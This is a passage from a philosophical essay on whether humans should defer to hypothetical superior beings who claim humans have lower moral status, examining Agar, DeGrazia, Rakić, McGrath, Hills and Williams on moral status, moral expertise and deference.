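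Agar has only three cases, and a bigger problem is that all of them are at or below the human level, while the question is whether the pattern continues above it. Astronomers, whereas, have good reason to think that the same physical laws hold on other planets. A woman walking into a swimming pool starts on dry tiles, then stands in the water, and then has to swim. The ocean is thousands of times deeper, but it has no fourth stage for her, because once she can't touch the bottom, the depth makes no difference to her. Buchanan thinks that moral status is like this, and the three cases fit his view as well as they fit Agar's.

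Neiders also points out that each step up depends on a new kind of capacity. Sheep have a higher status than rocks because sheep can feel. Persons have a higher status than sheep because they can do things such as hold one another to account, not because they feel more than sheep do. If the pattern continued, a fourth level would need another new kind of capacity, but Agar expects beings to reach that level by having much more practical reason.

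He could reply that large improvements sometimes produce new capacities. McMahan thinks humans came to be self-conscious and to act for reasons through gradual improvements in capacities that animals already had. Superior beings would plausibly have capacities we lack, then, but not every new capacity affects moral status. Bats can navigate by echoes and mice can't, but nobody thinks a bat's life counts for more because of this.

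Agar describes his three levels as observations. We can observe that a sheep struggles when it is hurt and that it doesn't make promises, but the claim that it matters less than a person is a disputed moral judgement. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that there is no principled way to hold both that all persons are equal and that persons are morally superior to animals. Most capacities come in degrees, so wherever someone draws a line, a being just below it is almost the same as a being just above. The paper concludes that crossing a threshold can make only a moderate difference, and that any large difference in status must come from being a long way above or below it. But if distance matters a lot between persons and animals, it would be inconsistent to say that it doesn't matter at all among persons. The paper rejects the superiority of persons over animals. If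 that is right, only two levels, rocks and sentient beings, remain as evidence for a fourth.

Relying on these moral judgements is also in tension with the case for deferring. Agar uses human judgements about rocks, sheep and persons to predict what superior beings would think. If human judgements about moral status are unreliable, superior beings may reject all three levels, and the prediction fails. If those judgements are reliable enough to support the prediction, humans have some reason to stand by them when superior beings disagree.

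Agar's best answer would be that humans are fairly good judges of beings at or below their own level and very poor judges of beings above it. This position is consistent and would justify deferring about post-persons. But the newcomers' announcement is about humans, whom on this view humans can judge fairly well.

### Whether a higher status is possible

The philosopher David DeGrazia has tried to describe post-persons directly. He imagines that by 2145, planned genetic changes have produced beings who typically speak ten or twelve languages and are impartial whenever they should be. They so rarely act against their better judgement that they consider it a psychological disorder. They debate whether ordinary humans, whom they regard as haphazard moral agents, have a lower moral status.

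DeGrazia thinks the beings of 2145 would have about as much reason to believe that they outrank humans as humans have to believe that they outrank animals. A well-trained dog is slightly accountable, since its owner can expect it to come when called and not to bite friends of the family. People who base status on accountability still place the dog below persons because it is so much less accountable. The beings of 2145 could place humans below themselves for the same reason.

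Buchanan replied that such beings would be more admirable than humans but wouldn't have a higher status. This fits the usual view that generous people have no stronger right not to be killed than mean ones. Buchanan also said that even the cleverest dog isn't accountable for its reasons. He then argued that if every increase in accountability raises status, humans aren't equal to one another, and if only some increases do, DeGrazia has to say where the next threshold lies. DeGrazia hasn't done so, and neither has Agar, though Agar offers an explanation for why he can't.

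DeGrazia himself tentatively prefers to abandon levels of status. On what he calls the Respect Model, persons have a special status that protects them from being sacrificed for the general good, and animals have a lesser one. On the Interests Model, which he prefers, every sentient being has the same status, and differences in treatment come from what each has at stake. If four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat that can hold only four, the people should throw the dog overboard because it would lose less by dying than any of them would. Superior beings would then have the same status as humans and dogs.

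This is less reassuring for humans than it sounds. Douglas pointed out that superior beings might have more interests than we do, or stronger ones, and that others would then owe them more even if everyone's status were equal. In a lifeboat with such beings, a human might be the one thrown overboard, as the dog was. He added that humans have a selfish reason to prefer theories on which nobody outranks them, and that this preference isn't evidence for those theories.

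Michael Hauskeller is sceptical about higher status for a different reason. He thinks talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacities that strike us as morally relevant. To say that a rock has zero status is to say that it can't think or feel, so nothing we do to it affects it. If he is right, superior beings couldn't discover a higher rank beyond their capacities and the reasons those capacities give others. They would have to point to a capacity and explain why it mattered.

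Others find it suspicious that humans happen to be at the top. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan's response fails. Neiders quotes his remark that it would be "surprising good fortune" if the highest threshold lay just below the level of ordinary adults. McMahan agrees with Buchanan that improving our existing capacities probably wouldn't create a higher status, but he thinks new capacities might. He also finds a single threshold with all humans above it and all animals below "too congenial to be true".

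The suspicion is reasonable, but the coincidence may be smaller than it looks. Suppose that the highest threshold is the ability to give reasons and ask for them. Any being that asks whether it has the highest status can do this, so every being that asks will find itself above the threshold. That doesn't show that this is the highest threshold, but if it is, it's not much of a coincidence that humans are above it. Neiders suspects the other side of bias too, because philosophers who imagine post-persons as having much more of what humans value in themselves may be assuming that the whole universe shares human priorities.

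In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel (2026) describes three ways a being might matter more than a human. One is to have far more of something that already matters, such as happiness, rationality or the ability to flourish. But people don't usually think that someone with intense joys and sorrows matters more than someone with a calm temperament. A superior being would therefore need so much more that the difference became one of kind. Otherwise, it would have equal status but more at stake.

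A being might also have some valuable capacity that humans can't conceive of, just as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Someone who thinks only one thing matters, such as pleasure, can reject this possibility, but Schwitzgebel argues that people who think several things matter have no clear reason to believe humans have all of them. This seems the most promising way for a being to have a higher status, though it gives humans no way to tell whether any particular being has such a capacity.

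The third possibility is that we can't count some beings as one person each. Schwitzgebel imagines an artificial person that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again. He thinks there may be no definite answer to whether it counts as one person, a hundred, or something in between, and that people might give it more weight than a single human for some purposes. But a hundred people together also have more weight than one person, and nobody thinks this lowers the one person's status.

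### Ranking higher and ranking lower

Even if the newcomers had a higher moral status than humans, it wouldn't follow that humans had a lower status than they thought. McMahan gives some numbers that help to show this. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that it is permissible to kill one innocent person if this is the only way to save about a thousand others from being wrongfully killed. He then asks how the number might change for "supra-persons", his term for post-persons:

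| Who would be killed | Who would be saved | Number that might justify it |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary person | Ordinary people | About 1,000 |
| One ordinary person | Supra-persons | 900 or 950 |
| One supra-person | Ordinary people | 1,100 or even 2,000 |

The first row is the same whether or not supra-persons exist. Humans would owe one another what they owed before, and McMahan allows that all humans might still have higher moral status than any animal. On the second row, sacrificing humans is slightly easier to justify, but only to save supra-persons. Someone who learned that this row was correct would learn how much supra-persons matter, but would have no reason to think she had overestimated her own moral status.

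Neiders objects that the numbers don't establish that some beings are more inviolable than others. Inviolability doesn't necessarily come in degrees just because it is sometimes permissible to kill an innocent person. That's correct, but the numbers still show what a higher status would involve if there were one.

Agar thinks that humans would lose much more. At present, nobody may kill a person in a medical experiment, even if the results would greatly benefit others. Persons might have this protection because they are capable of practical reason, and they would then keep it when post-persons arrived. Agar prefers another explanation, that persons are protected because nobody has a higher status, which means they would lose the protection. He thinks that beings may generally be sacrificed to benefit those with a higher status. His examples are feeding carrots to rabbits and experimenting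 on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases.

These examples don't support the second explanation over the first. Carrots and monkeys aren't capable of practical reason in the relevant sense, so both explanations imply that they lack the protection persons have. To decide between the explanations, Agar would need an example of a being that can reason practically but that others may still sacrifice for someone of higher status. There are no uncontroversial examples, and the ones people used to accept, such as slaves and their masters, are now standard cases of moral error.

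Agar also predicts that the existence of post-persons would leave humans worse off overall, as the existence of humans has probably left rhesus monkeys worse off. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, notes a flaw in this comparison. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat humans only in morally justified ways, whereas humans often mistreat monkeys. The right comparison is with a world in which humans treated animals only as morality allows, and it is much less clear that monkeys would be worse off in that world than if humans did not exist.

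In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, Terrill (2021) discusses the fear that ordinary humans would be easier to sacrifice, which he calls the "inequality of immunity problem". He argues that this problem need not rationally worry people who accept the Respect Model, though they may worry about it for selfish reasons.

Even on the most pessimistic version of Agar's view, humans would still matter for their own sake, as monkeys do, because he adds a fourth level of moral status above the third and removes nothing below it. Sparrow's fear that post-persons would judge humans to fall short of practical reason altogether needs a separate argument about what practical reason requires. Even if post-persons matter more than humans, they would also need such an argument to conclude that humans don't matter.

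### Rakić's stronger claim

The philosopher Vojin Rakić goes further than Agar. *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own* (Rakić 2015) starts from the premise that people often fail to do what they believe they should. He imagines himself, tired, grabbing the last seat on a bus before a heavily pregnant woman can take it, although he knows that it's wrong. A morally enhanced post-person would always act on its moral beliefs. Rakić thinks this difference, which ordinary humans can easily imagine, is great enough to give the post-person a higher moral status.

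He expects such beings to spare humans. People already have more qualms about wiping out chimpanzees or dogs than cockroaches, and morally better beings should have stronger qualms still. They might also feel that they owed something to those who created them. But if they did decide to annihilate humans, Rakić claims, their decision would "by necessity" be morally superior to humans' wish to continue to exist. He offers a short proof:

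1. Morally enhanced persons make better moral judgements than mere persons.
2. Post-persons, as he defines them, are morally enhanced.
3. So post-persons make better moral judgements than mere persons.

Rakić concludes that anyone who cares about morality should accept these beings' judgements and act on them. He adds that because people have a duty to improve their moral judgements, they also have a duty to create such beings, even if humanity might not survive.

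The conclusion follows from the premises, but it's unclear why anyone should accept the first premise. If moral enhancement means acting more consistently on one's moral beliefs, it doesn't guarantee better beliefs. Suppose another passenger believes pregnant women ought to stand, so he always takes the last seat. He acts consistently on his beliefs, but his moral judgement is worse than Rakić's. A newcomer that believed humans were worthless and consistently acted on that belief would be morally enhanced in the same sense.

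Rakić also says that moral enhancement includes a better understanding of morality. That makes the first premise much more plausible, because it becomes nearly true by definition. But it still doesn't establish that a decision to annihilate humans would be superior *by necessity*. An excellent doctor makes better diagnoses than a mediocre one, but may still misdiagnose a patient whom the mediocre doctor diagnoses correctly. Similarly, beings who generally judged better than humans could still be wrong about whether to annihilate them.

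The definition could exclude this possibility by counting beings as morally enhanced only if they judge better than humans on every moral question. Their decision would then be superior by definition. But to know whether the newcomers met that definition, humans would first have to find out whether the newcomers were right about humans' moral status.

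## Why greater ability is not by itself a reason to defer

Rakić defines his post-persons as better moral judges than humans, but all humans know about the newcomers is that they are far cleverer and have been right wherever anyone could check. Whether this makes them more likely to be right about who matters morally depends on what else is true of them.

Let us grant that there is a truth about human moral status. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* quotes the Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath, who argues that if there are deep and unobvious moral facts, we should expect some people to be better placed than others to discover them. McGrath told Pierson and Gibert, in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, that this holds for constructivists too. If moral truth is whatever comes out of a certain procedure of reasoning, some people will carry out the procedure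 better than others. So there could be moral experts, and superior beings could be among them. To get from the newcomers' ability to the conclusion that humans should believe them, we need further premises:

1. The newcomers mean what humans mean by "moral status".
2. Their ability makes them better judges of moral status, as well as of physics and mathematics.
3. They are saying what they really believe.
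4. They have no stake in the answer that distorts their judgement.
5. Humans can somehow check how reliable they are on such questions.
6. Beings of equal ability don't disagree with them.

These premises don't all have to hold perfectly, since an expert with a small stake in a question may still be worth believing. But the worse they fail, the weaker the announcement is as evidence. The rest of the discussion assumes the first premise, because if it is false, humans can accept the announcement without changing their minds about anything.

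### How much an announcement can prove

Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 5% chance that humans have the low status the newcomers ascribe to them, and a 90% chance that the newcomers would say so if humans did have it. How much their claim should change her first estimate depends on how likely they would be to make it if it were false.

Imagine 1,000 situations that all look the same to Nadia before the newcomers speak. Humans have the low status in 50 of them, and the newcomers say so in 45 of those. In the other 950, humans have the status they always thought they had. If the newcomers wrongly announce the low status in 10% of these, they make 95 false announcements. Nadia has heard one of 140 announcements, of which 45 are true, so she should now think it about 32% likely that humans have the low status. Other rates of error give very different results:

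| Chance of the announcement if it is false | True announcements | False announcements | Nadia's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 60% | 45 | 570 | 7% |
| 90% | 45 | 855 | 5% |

In the last row, the newcomers are just as likely to make the announcement whether or not it is true, so hearing it gives Nadia no information, however clever they are. In the first row, they rarely make the announcement when it is false, so she should conclude that humans probably do have the low status, even though she began almost sure that they didn't. The calculation therefore doesn't justify ignoring experts.

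The calculation uses Bayes's theorem, which multiplies Nadia's starting odds by the ratio of the two chances. Her starting odds are 1 to 19, so if the chances are 90% and 10%, the ratio is 9 and her odds become 9 to 19. If basic moral truths couldn't have been otherwise, the 1,000 situations represent only her uncertainty, as they would if she were wondering whether an unproved theorem was true.

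Nadia's doubts about her own judgement can change her starting probability without giving her a reason to trust the newcomers. She might reflect that people tend to overrate themselves, and start from 20% instead of 5%. But if the newcomers would have made the announcement whatever the truth was, she should still be at 20% after hearing it.

### Whether cleverness carries over to moral status

Agar supports deference by comparing humans to students who accept what better mathematicians tell them, though even in mathematics he says only that the students should "sometimes" believe it. David Wasserman replied that it is extreme, even for a moral realist, to expect experts to reason their way to moral truths as they do to mathematical ones. He pointed out that Michael Smith, whose theory Agar relies on, makes a much more modest appeal to the gradual consensus that has emerged about slavery,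 workers' and women's rights, and democracy.

Wasserman is right that this record gives Agar less support than he needs. It suggests that people can make moral progress, but it doesn't show that the cleverest people make it first. Aristotle, one of the ablest reasoners who ever lived, defended slavery. If lack of ability had been the main obstacle to moral progress, we would expect the ablest people in each generation to have been reliably ahead of everyone else, as they often are in mathematics. McGrath mentions some thinkers who were ahead of their time, such as Jeremy Bentham on animals and John Stuart Mill on women. But she also thinks that attitudes to same-sex couples changed quickly in the 1990s because well-liked public figures came out as gay, which required no exceptional reasoning.

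Ability clearly helps with some parts of moral judgement. McGrath distinguishes between impure and pure moral deference. Someone who accepts a history professor's view that a certain Nazi was the worst of them all is deferring impurely, because they are relying on the professor's knowledge of what that man did, which isn't moral information. Pure moral deference is accepting a moral judgement from someone who has no more information than you do, because you think their moral judgement is better. Her example is a man who knows all about factory farming and sees nothing wrong with eating meat, but believes it's wrong because his wife says so.

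It would often be sensible to defer to superior beings on a moral question because they know more of the relevant non-moral facts, which is called impure deference. If they discovered that lobsters suffer far more than biologists had thought, a person who already believed that suffering matters could change her view of lobsters on their word. The case is different if they accept that humans think, plan and suffer but conclude that humans don't matter anyway, because they aren't relying on a fact that humans had missed. If they did rely on a surprising fact, such as that humans lack free will, humans could defer to them about free will and still ask why a being without it shouldn't matter.

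Peter Singer proposes five marks of a moral expert: reasoning logically, understanding moral concepts, knowing the main ethical theories, being well informed, and having time to think. The newcomers would do better than any human on all five. McGrath objects that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify too, and that professors who have all five to a very high degree still disagree about all sorts of moral questions. Some of them must be wrong, so meeting the criteria doesn't make a person reliable. Disagreement might disappear among much cleverer beings, but we can't infer this from humans, because extra training has often given them better arguments on both sides.

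Even Rakić accuses Agar of a bias towards cognitive criteria. The newcomers' success in mathematics and physics is no evidence that they always act on their moral beliefs, as Rakić himself requires.

### Sincerity and self-interest

Agar's argument applies only to sincere beings. A long record of honesty about physics would be some evidence that the newcomers are sincere about humans, but they might have had no reason to lie about physics.

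Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, takes experts to be people whose testimony in their field others ought to trust. He points out that someone could know much more about morality than other people and still give testimony that doesn't deserve their trust. He also discusses the saying that a lawyer who represents himself has a fool for a client. Such a lawyer still knows the law, but his closeness to the case may make his advice less reliable than usual.

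Judging by Agar's own predictions, the newcomers may be in the lawyer's position. He expects that if post-persons developed from humans, ordinary humans would be ideal subjects for research into post-persons' diseases, as monkeys are for ours. Post-persons would probably also find uses for human brains and bodies that no human could think of. Agar also mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will spread through the universe and turn all matter, which could include people, into material for thinking. Beings with such plans would gain enormously by concluding that humans may be sacrificed.

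Agar assumes that post-persons would treat humans only as morality allows. This is reasonable when he is asking how humans would fare under a correct morality, but it can't support trust in post-persons' judgement, because it presupposes that they judge correctly, which is what humans are trying to find out. Wasserman also doubted that enhanced beings would reach such a conclusion in good faith.

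Suppose the newcomers wrongly deny moral status to 10% of the beings that have it when they have nothing to gain, but to 60% when they want those beings' land. If they want the Earth, Nadia should move to 7% instead of 32%. It isn't obvious whether greater intelligence would raise or lower these error rates, because cleverer beings may be better at noticing their own bias but would also be better at finding arguments for whatever suits them.

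The newcomers' announcement would be more persuasive if it went against their own interests. If they travelled for centuries to settle on Earth and then left because they concluded that lobsters matter morally, humans would have good reason to reconsider the moral status of lobsters.

Humans have a stake too. Almost nobody wants to learn that killing their children for convenience is permissible, and that makes it easy to overrate the arguments for human moral status. McGrath recalls Montaigne's advice that someone caught up in a quarrel should ask a passing stranger to judge it, because involvement doesn't distort the stranger's judgement. But the newcomers are a party to this quarrel. A better judge would be a third species, as clever as the newcomers, with no use for humans or their planet and no ties to either side. If it studied humanity and reported that humans don't matter, humans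 would have much more cause for alarm than if the newcomers said so.

### The credentials problem

We can often identify an expert without being one. McGrath points out that anyone can test a weather app by going outside, or a cobbler by wearing the shoes. Someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find out whose directions lead to the stadium. These checks are independent because they don't require the skill being tested.

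It is hard to find such a check in ethics. Peter Singer and Christine Korsgaard hold different moral theories and will give different answers to some questions. To decide which of them is more reliable, people have to use their own moral judgement about which answers are right. People with good judgement may choose well but have less need of an expert, while people with bad judgement will tend to choose an adviser who shares it. Cholbi calls this the credentials problem.

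Cholbi later argues that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct moral theory, so a moral expert must be a utilitarian if utilitarianism is true and a Kantian if Kantianism is true. This makes experts harder to recognise, because we would first need some idea of which theory is correct. If the newcomers hold that only extremely intelligent beings matter, humans can't establish that the newcomers are experts without first considering whether that view is true.

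Mathematics is different because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. It takes some work to find the factors of 8,633, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm them. Someone who could never have found a long proof may still check each step, or run a program that does. Even Agar's example of 0.99 recurring comes with a short argument that a doubter can follow.

The newcomers could offer a proof about humans that would pass the same kind of check:

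1. A being has moral status only if it can follow a single line of thought for a century.
2. No human can do that.
3. So no human has moral status.

The argument's steps are valid and its second line is true, but the dispute is about its first line, which no proof checker can assess. Mathematicians can't prove their axioms either, though they mostly agree on which ones to use, and those who disagree can each study what follows from their own. But when humans and superior beings start from different claims about who matters, they can't both get their way over what happens to the humans.

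McGrath thinks that our inability to check moral expertise is a matter of degree. If moral philosophers had a breakthrough and all came to agree, it might become easier to see who the experts are. She also says that bad moral policies may have bad results, so unrest in a society is some evidence that it is unjust. Similarly, if people who take someone's advice usually end up with happier families and fewer regrets, that is some reason to think the advice was good.

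Such evidence is less useful here. Suppose a city tries living by the newcomers' view, and its weakest people soon become miserable. Humans will count this as evidence against the view. The newcomers will reply that the experiment went well, since nobody who matters was hurt. Both sides can agree on what happened, but a person must already think the weakest people matter to count their misery as a bad result.

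A record of past disagreements would be better evidence. McGrath suggests that if you and I have often disagreed about moral questions, and I have usually come round to your view after further thought, I have reason to think you are more likely to be right where we still disagree. Perhaps the newcomers once told humans that solitary confinement was much crueller than people realised and that the poor were owed more than charity, and most people resisted both claims at first but later accepted them. After twenty such cases, Nadia should take their next moral claim seriously even if it seems absurd to her.

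This could largely satisfy the fifth premise. It would be weaker evidence if the newcomers were very skilled persuaders, because people might then have accepted false claims as readily as true ones. We would want to know whether people still agreed years later, after hearing the best replies. A good record on prisons, where the newcomers had nothing to gain, is also weaker evidence of their reliability on a question in which they have a large stake. And their earlier claims may have impressed people because they revealed human suffering that others had ignored. If the newcomers now say that human suffering never mattered, they are rejecting the judgement that made them seem wise.

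One fair objection is that humans can't independently check their own moral judgement any more than they can check the newcomers'. Hills (2013) observes in *Moral Testimony* that worries about the reliability of moral judgement apply equally to one's own, and that a person looking for advice needs only someone with the experience and judgement to be right about the question at hand, not someone who is always right about morality. Both points are correct and should make humans less confident, as Nadia was when she started from 20%. But they don't show that the newcomers are the right people to ask. The experience most relevant to whether a human life matters may be the experience of living one, which humans have and the newcomers lack.

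### When equally able beings disagree

Nadia might be more impressed if a second newcomer agreed with the first. Suppose each has a 90% chance of announcing the low status if it is real and a 10% chance if it isn't, and that they reached their conclusions independently. The first announcement raised her odds from 1:19 to 9:19, and the second multiplies them by 9 again, to 81:19, so she should now be 81% sure that humans have the low status. If the second newcomer is a copy of the first, or simply repeats what its teacher said, its agreement adds nothing and she should stay at 32%. If it is independent and equally reliable but says that humans matter as much as they thought, the two verdicts cancel out and she is back at 5%.

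How the newcomers came to agree therefore matters much more than how many of them agree. Humans have also met only one superior species. Others might exist that would reject the announcement, and humans can't ask them.

McGrath draws a sceptical conclusion about human disagreements from a similar thought. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman (2014) reconstructs McGrath's argument from two claims. The first is that I should weigh other people's opinions about as heavily as my own if those people are as likely as I am to be right. The second is that since we have no independent check on who is right about morality, I should treat everyone as equally likely to be right about it. Sherman observes that these claims imply I am probably wrong whenever a large majority disagrees with me, so I should become confident of the majority's view, not just less confident of my own. By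 the same reasoning, if the newcomers outnumbered humans, humans should accept the announcement even if the newcomers were no cleverer.

The philosopher David Killoren suggests that most people in history who were at least as well placed to judge as we are may have found slavery acceptable. Sherman doubts this, partly because the surviving opinions come mostly from the powerful, who benefited from slavery, and partly because many of its defenders believed falsehoods about race. Sherman argues that the view that matters is the one that prevails among people free of such disadvantages, even if they are few. Humans could apply this to the newcomers by finding out what those with no stake in the Earth believe, or those who grew up outside the culture that made the announcement. If they mostly think that humans matter, the confidence of the majority of newcomers counts for little.

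### Taking a moral claim on trust

Suppose all six premises hold well enough. The newcomers say that humans don't matter and that no human could follow the reasons. Should humans believe this on their word alone?

Many philosophers find it odd to defer to someone else's moral judgment, even when the adviser is reliable. Hills explains this by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give one in her own words, and work out what the same reasons imply in similar cases. People acquire these abilities through practice, and usually can't get them just by being told the answer. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him that doing so is right does the right thing, but on Hills's view his act lacks moral worth, because he isn't responding to the reasons that make it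 right.

If Nadia accepted the announcement on trust, she wouldn't know how to apply it. She couldn't tell whether the newcomers' reasons also applied to chimpanzees, or would still apply to humans who lived for 500 years. Hills also discusses Robert Howell's proposal that a belief taken on trust may not fit with the rest of a person's character. Nadia might sincerely say that humans don't matter and still be horrified when someone hurt a child.

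None of this shows that deferring would be a mistake. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a reply to Hills, grants that relying on others' moral testimony gives people at most knowledge, not understanding. But something can be less than ideal without being bad, and refusing reliable testimony doesn't produce understanding either. Hills herself allows that people with biased or poor judgement should sometimes do as they are told. She describes Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but notices only blatant cases. When women he has reason to trust tell him that a man is sexist, he should believe them even if he can't see why. If humans are as bad at judging their own status as Peter is at spotting sexism, perhaps they should also defer to better judges.

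David Enoch defends deference in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people are morally required to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal. If a moral expert is less likely to be wrong than someone else, that person may be required to defer to the expert, and doing so may even be admirable. For example, if a doctor suspects that her hospital's consent rules are unfair but knows that a colleague judges such matters much better, she should defer to the colleague rather than risk wronging her patients for the sake of thinking for herself.

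Enoch's argument is persuasive once we know who the expert is, but it supports the newcomers less than it might seem to, because the possible mistakes aren't equally serious. Humans who wrongly accept the announcement and start treating one another as worthless will commit terrible wrongs, whereas humans who wrongly reject it and go on sparing one another will usually wrong nobody. A cautious person therefore has more reason to change course when an expert warns that an act may be wrong than when an expert says that a forbidden act is harmless. But if sparing humans would deprive the newcomers of something important, humans would risk wronging the newcomers by insisting on their own status, and would have to compare the two risks.

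In *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski gives authorities a much larger role, modeling her account on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. She argues that when an authority believes something, this gives me a reason to believe it that replaces my other reasons on the subject, rather than being weighed alongside them. The reason also doesn't depend on what the authority believes, so if it had believed the opposite, I would have had the same reason to believe the opposite.

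On this view, if the newcomers were authorities for Nadia, she would have to set aside everything she thought she knew about why people matter, and her 5% would drop out of the calculation. But Zagzebski also says that someone is an authority for me when I judge conscientiously that I am more likely to form a belief that survives my own conscientious reflection by believing what they believe than by working it out for myself. So Nadia has to use her own judgement to decide whether the newcomers qualify, and the credentials problem arises again. She also has to ask whether the belief that her children don't matter would survive her reflection, and most parents would have good reason to doubt that it would.

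The content of a belief also seems relevant to whether we should go on trusting its source. A driver whose navigation app has never been wrong can reasonably follow it down an unfamiliar road, but if it directs her into a lake, she should conclude from what she knows about lakes that the app has gone wrong. Similarly, if a being denies that humans matter, our reasons for thinking that we do are also reasons to doubt its reliability about moral status.

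Other philosophers have objected to replacing one's own reasons. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that doing so causes problems when a person already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. It would be strange if Nadia lost her own grounds for thinking cruelty wrong as soon as she learned that the newcomers agreed with her. *To preempt or not to preempt* argues that we should neither always replace our reasons with an authority's nor always add the two together. This seems right, since a patient who knows nothing about medicine has little to add to her surgeon's opinion of a scan but may know a great deal about how much pain she can bear.

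### The slaveholder who dismisses his critics

The most troubling objection is that a slaveholder could have used every argument in this section. If wiser critics had told a planter in the 1840s that the people he owned mattered as much as he did, he could have replied that nobody can check who is right about morality, that able men disagreed about slavery, and that northern abolitionists had interests of their own. He could have added that he found it absurd to think his whole way of life was a crime. He would have done far better to defer, and humans who dismiss the newcomers may be making the same mistake.

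The planter does have a way to discover that his judgement is unreliable. Sherman reports that McGrath, pressed by the philosopher Nathan King, accepted that abolitionists had good reason to think they were better placed to judge than their opponents, because large financial interests in the slave trade had skewed their opponents' moral judgement. Money distorts people's views on many other subjects, so it probably distorts their moral views too, although nobody can check this independently.

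Sherman proposes a general test for claiming this kind of advantage in a moral dispute:

- Most people who have considered the matter agree that it is an advantage.
- Opponents who thought about it would probably have to admit this themselves.
- There is a plausible explanation of why they haven't noticed that they lack it.

The planter's critics can pass this test. He would readily agree that profit clouds a rival merchant's judgement, but he hasn't applied the thought to himself because he grew up on a plantation where everyone he respected owned slaves. Sherman thinks dogmatism is a disadvantage of the same kind. If the planter refuses to consider that he might be wrong about slavery, he will almost certainly not correct any mistake he has made about it.

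Some of this applies to humans too. They benefit from believing that they matter, and most have never seriously considered that they might not. If they refuse to hear the newcomers' arguments, they are being dogmatic in the way Sherman describes.

But humans differ from the planter in one way. He profited from denying other people's moral status, which makes him more like the newcomers. The people he enslaved also had a stake in the question, since their freedom depended on it, and they were right about their own moral status. Having a stake is a reason to examine someone's arguments more carefully, but it doesn't show that the person is wrong. If a brilliant planter had told an enslaved woman that she didn't matter and wasn't clever enough to understand why, she would have had no reason to believe him.

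The planter's critics also gave him reasons. They described what it was like to be sold away from one's family, and pointed out that he would never accept such treatment himself. He could have understood these arguments, and his failure was not giving them a fair hearing. If his critics had offered only a verdict, his financial interest would have been a good reason to doubt his own view, but he would still have needed a reason to trust theirs.

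Humans should likewise listen carefully to the newcomers' reasons, including those humans can only partly follow. Those reasons may support a different conclusion from the newcomers' verdict. Suppose the newcomers say that humans kill pigs for food because pigs reason so much less well than humans, and that the same difference separates humans from the newcomers. This argument is uncomfortable, and ignoring it because of who is making it would be dishonest. But a person who thinks it through might decide that the comparison is fair and that humans have been wrong about pigs.

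## Whether a correct verdict would oblige us to accept it

Suppose humans examine the newcomers' reasons for years and conclude that the newcomers are right and humans have no moral status. Believing this would still be different from submitting to whatever treatment the newcomers planned. A doctor may be right that one of Ana's kidneys would save a stranger's life, and even that Ana ought to give it up. It doesn't follow that the doctor may take the kidney, or that Ana must not resist if he tries.

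If the verdict is true, the newcomers wrong nobody by killing humans, but that doesn't settle what humans should do. Someone who thinks flies have no moral status will think it permissible to swat one, but won't think the fly ought to stay where it is. Unlike flies, humans can have duties, and if the newcomers matter morally, humans would need a justification for killing them in self-defence, though much less of one for running away. Parents would also keep the reason to protect their children that comes from being their parents.

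The newcomers might reach a more demanding verdict, accepting that humans matter but concluding, correctly, that the universe would be better without them. Then it seems that humans ought to cooperate. The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that anyone who reached this conclusion should ask how they had arrived at it.

### Important to us

Williams discusses such a case at the end of *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. The essay is mainly about giving humans special consideration simply because they are human, which Peter Singer calls speciesism and compares to racism. Williams thinks critics like Singer have made a deep mistake. In a description of his lecture on the subject, which appears in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he accused them of trying to "project human attitudes onto the universe".

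Williams traces the mistake to an old assumption that the human condition matters in the scheme of things. Renaissance writers such as Petrarch, who celebrated human excellence, shared this assumption with Luther, who thought humans wretched and fallen. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell kept part of it when he dwelt on the tiny Earth and the pitiless expanses of space. Russell still gave humans a score for cosmic importance, but a very low one. His friend Frank Ramsey was less impressed by the size of the universe.

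Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anyone could score our importance. If there is no test of cosmic significance, humans haven't failed one, and they are still important from their own point of view. People who favour humans over other animals may only be expressing the fact that humans are more important *to us*, and needn't believe that humans are more important, "period".

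If the newcomers mean that humans have no importance on a cosmic scale, Williams would answer that no such scale exists. If they mean that humans are unimportant to *them*, humans can agree and remain as important to one another as before.

But the newcomers might mean neither. Torrance's realism requires only that a being's suffering gives others reasons, whether or not it has any cosmic importance. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of course notes on Williams's essay, makes a similar objection. People can argue from the human point of view that humans are no more important than other animals, just as Williams argues from it that they are.

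Williams replies by asking what the critics would put in place of being human. Singer thinks that killing humans is especially serious because of capacities such as self-awareness and rationality, which make someone a person. Why should those capacities count when being human doesn't? If they count because we value them, we also value being human. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, Williams thinks that the critics are relying on a cosmic scale of value again. Insects have spectacular abilities too, and there is no cosmic standard by which philosophy ranks above metamorphosis.

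This puts the two kinds of value on the same footing only for someone who already accepts that values come only from what people care about. A realist can say that suffering gives us reasons and species membership doesn't.

### An observer who takes on all suffering

Many utilitarians explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer, the figure Firth used to define moral truth. Their observer registers all the suffering in the world equally. Humans care most about suffering that is close to them, and imagining the observer is supposed to correct this bias.

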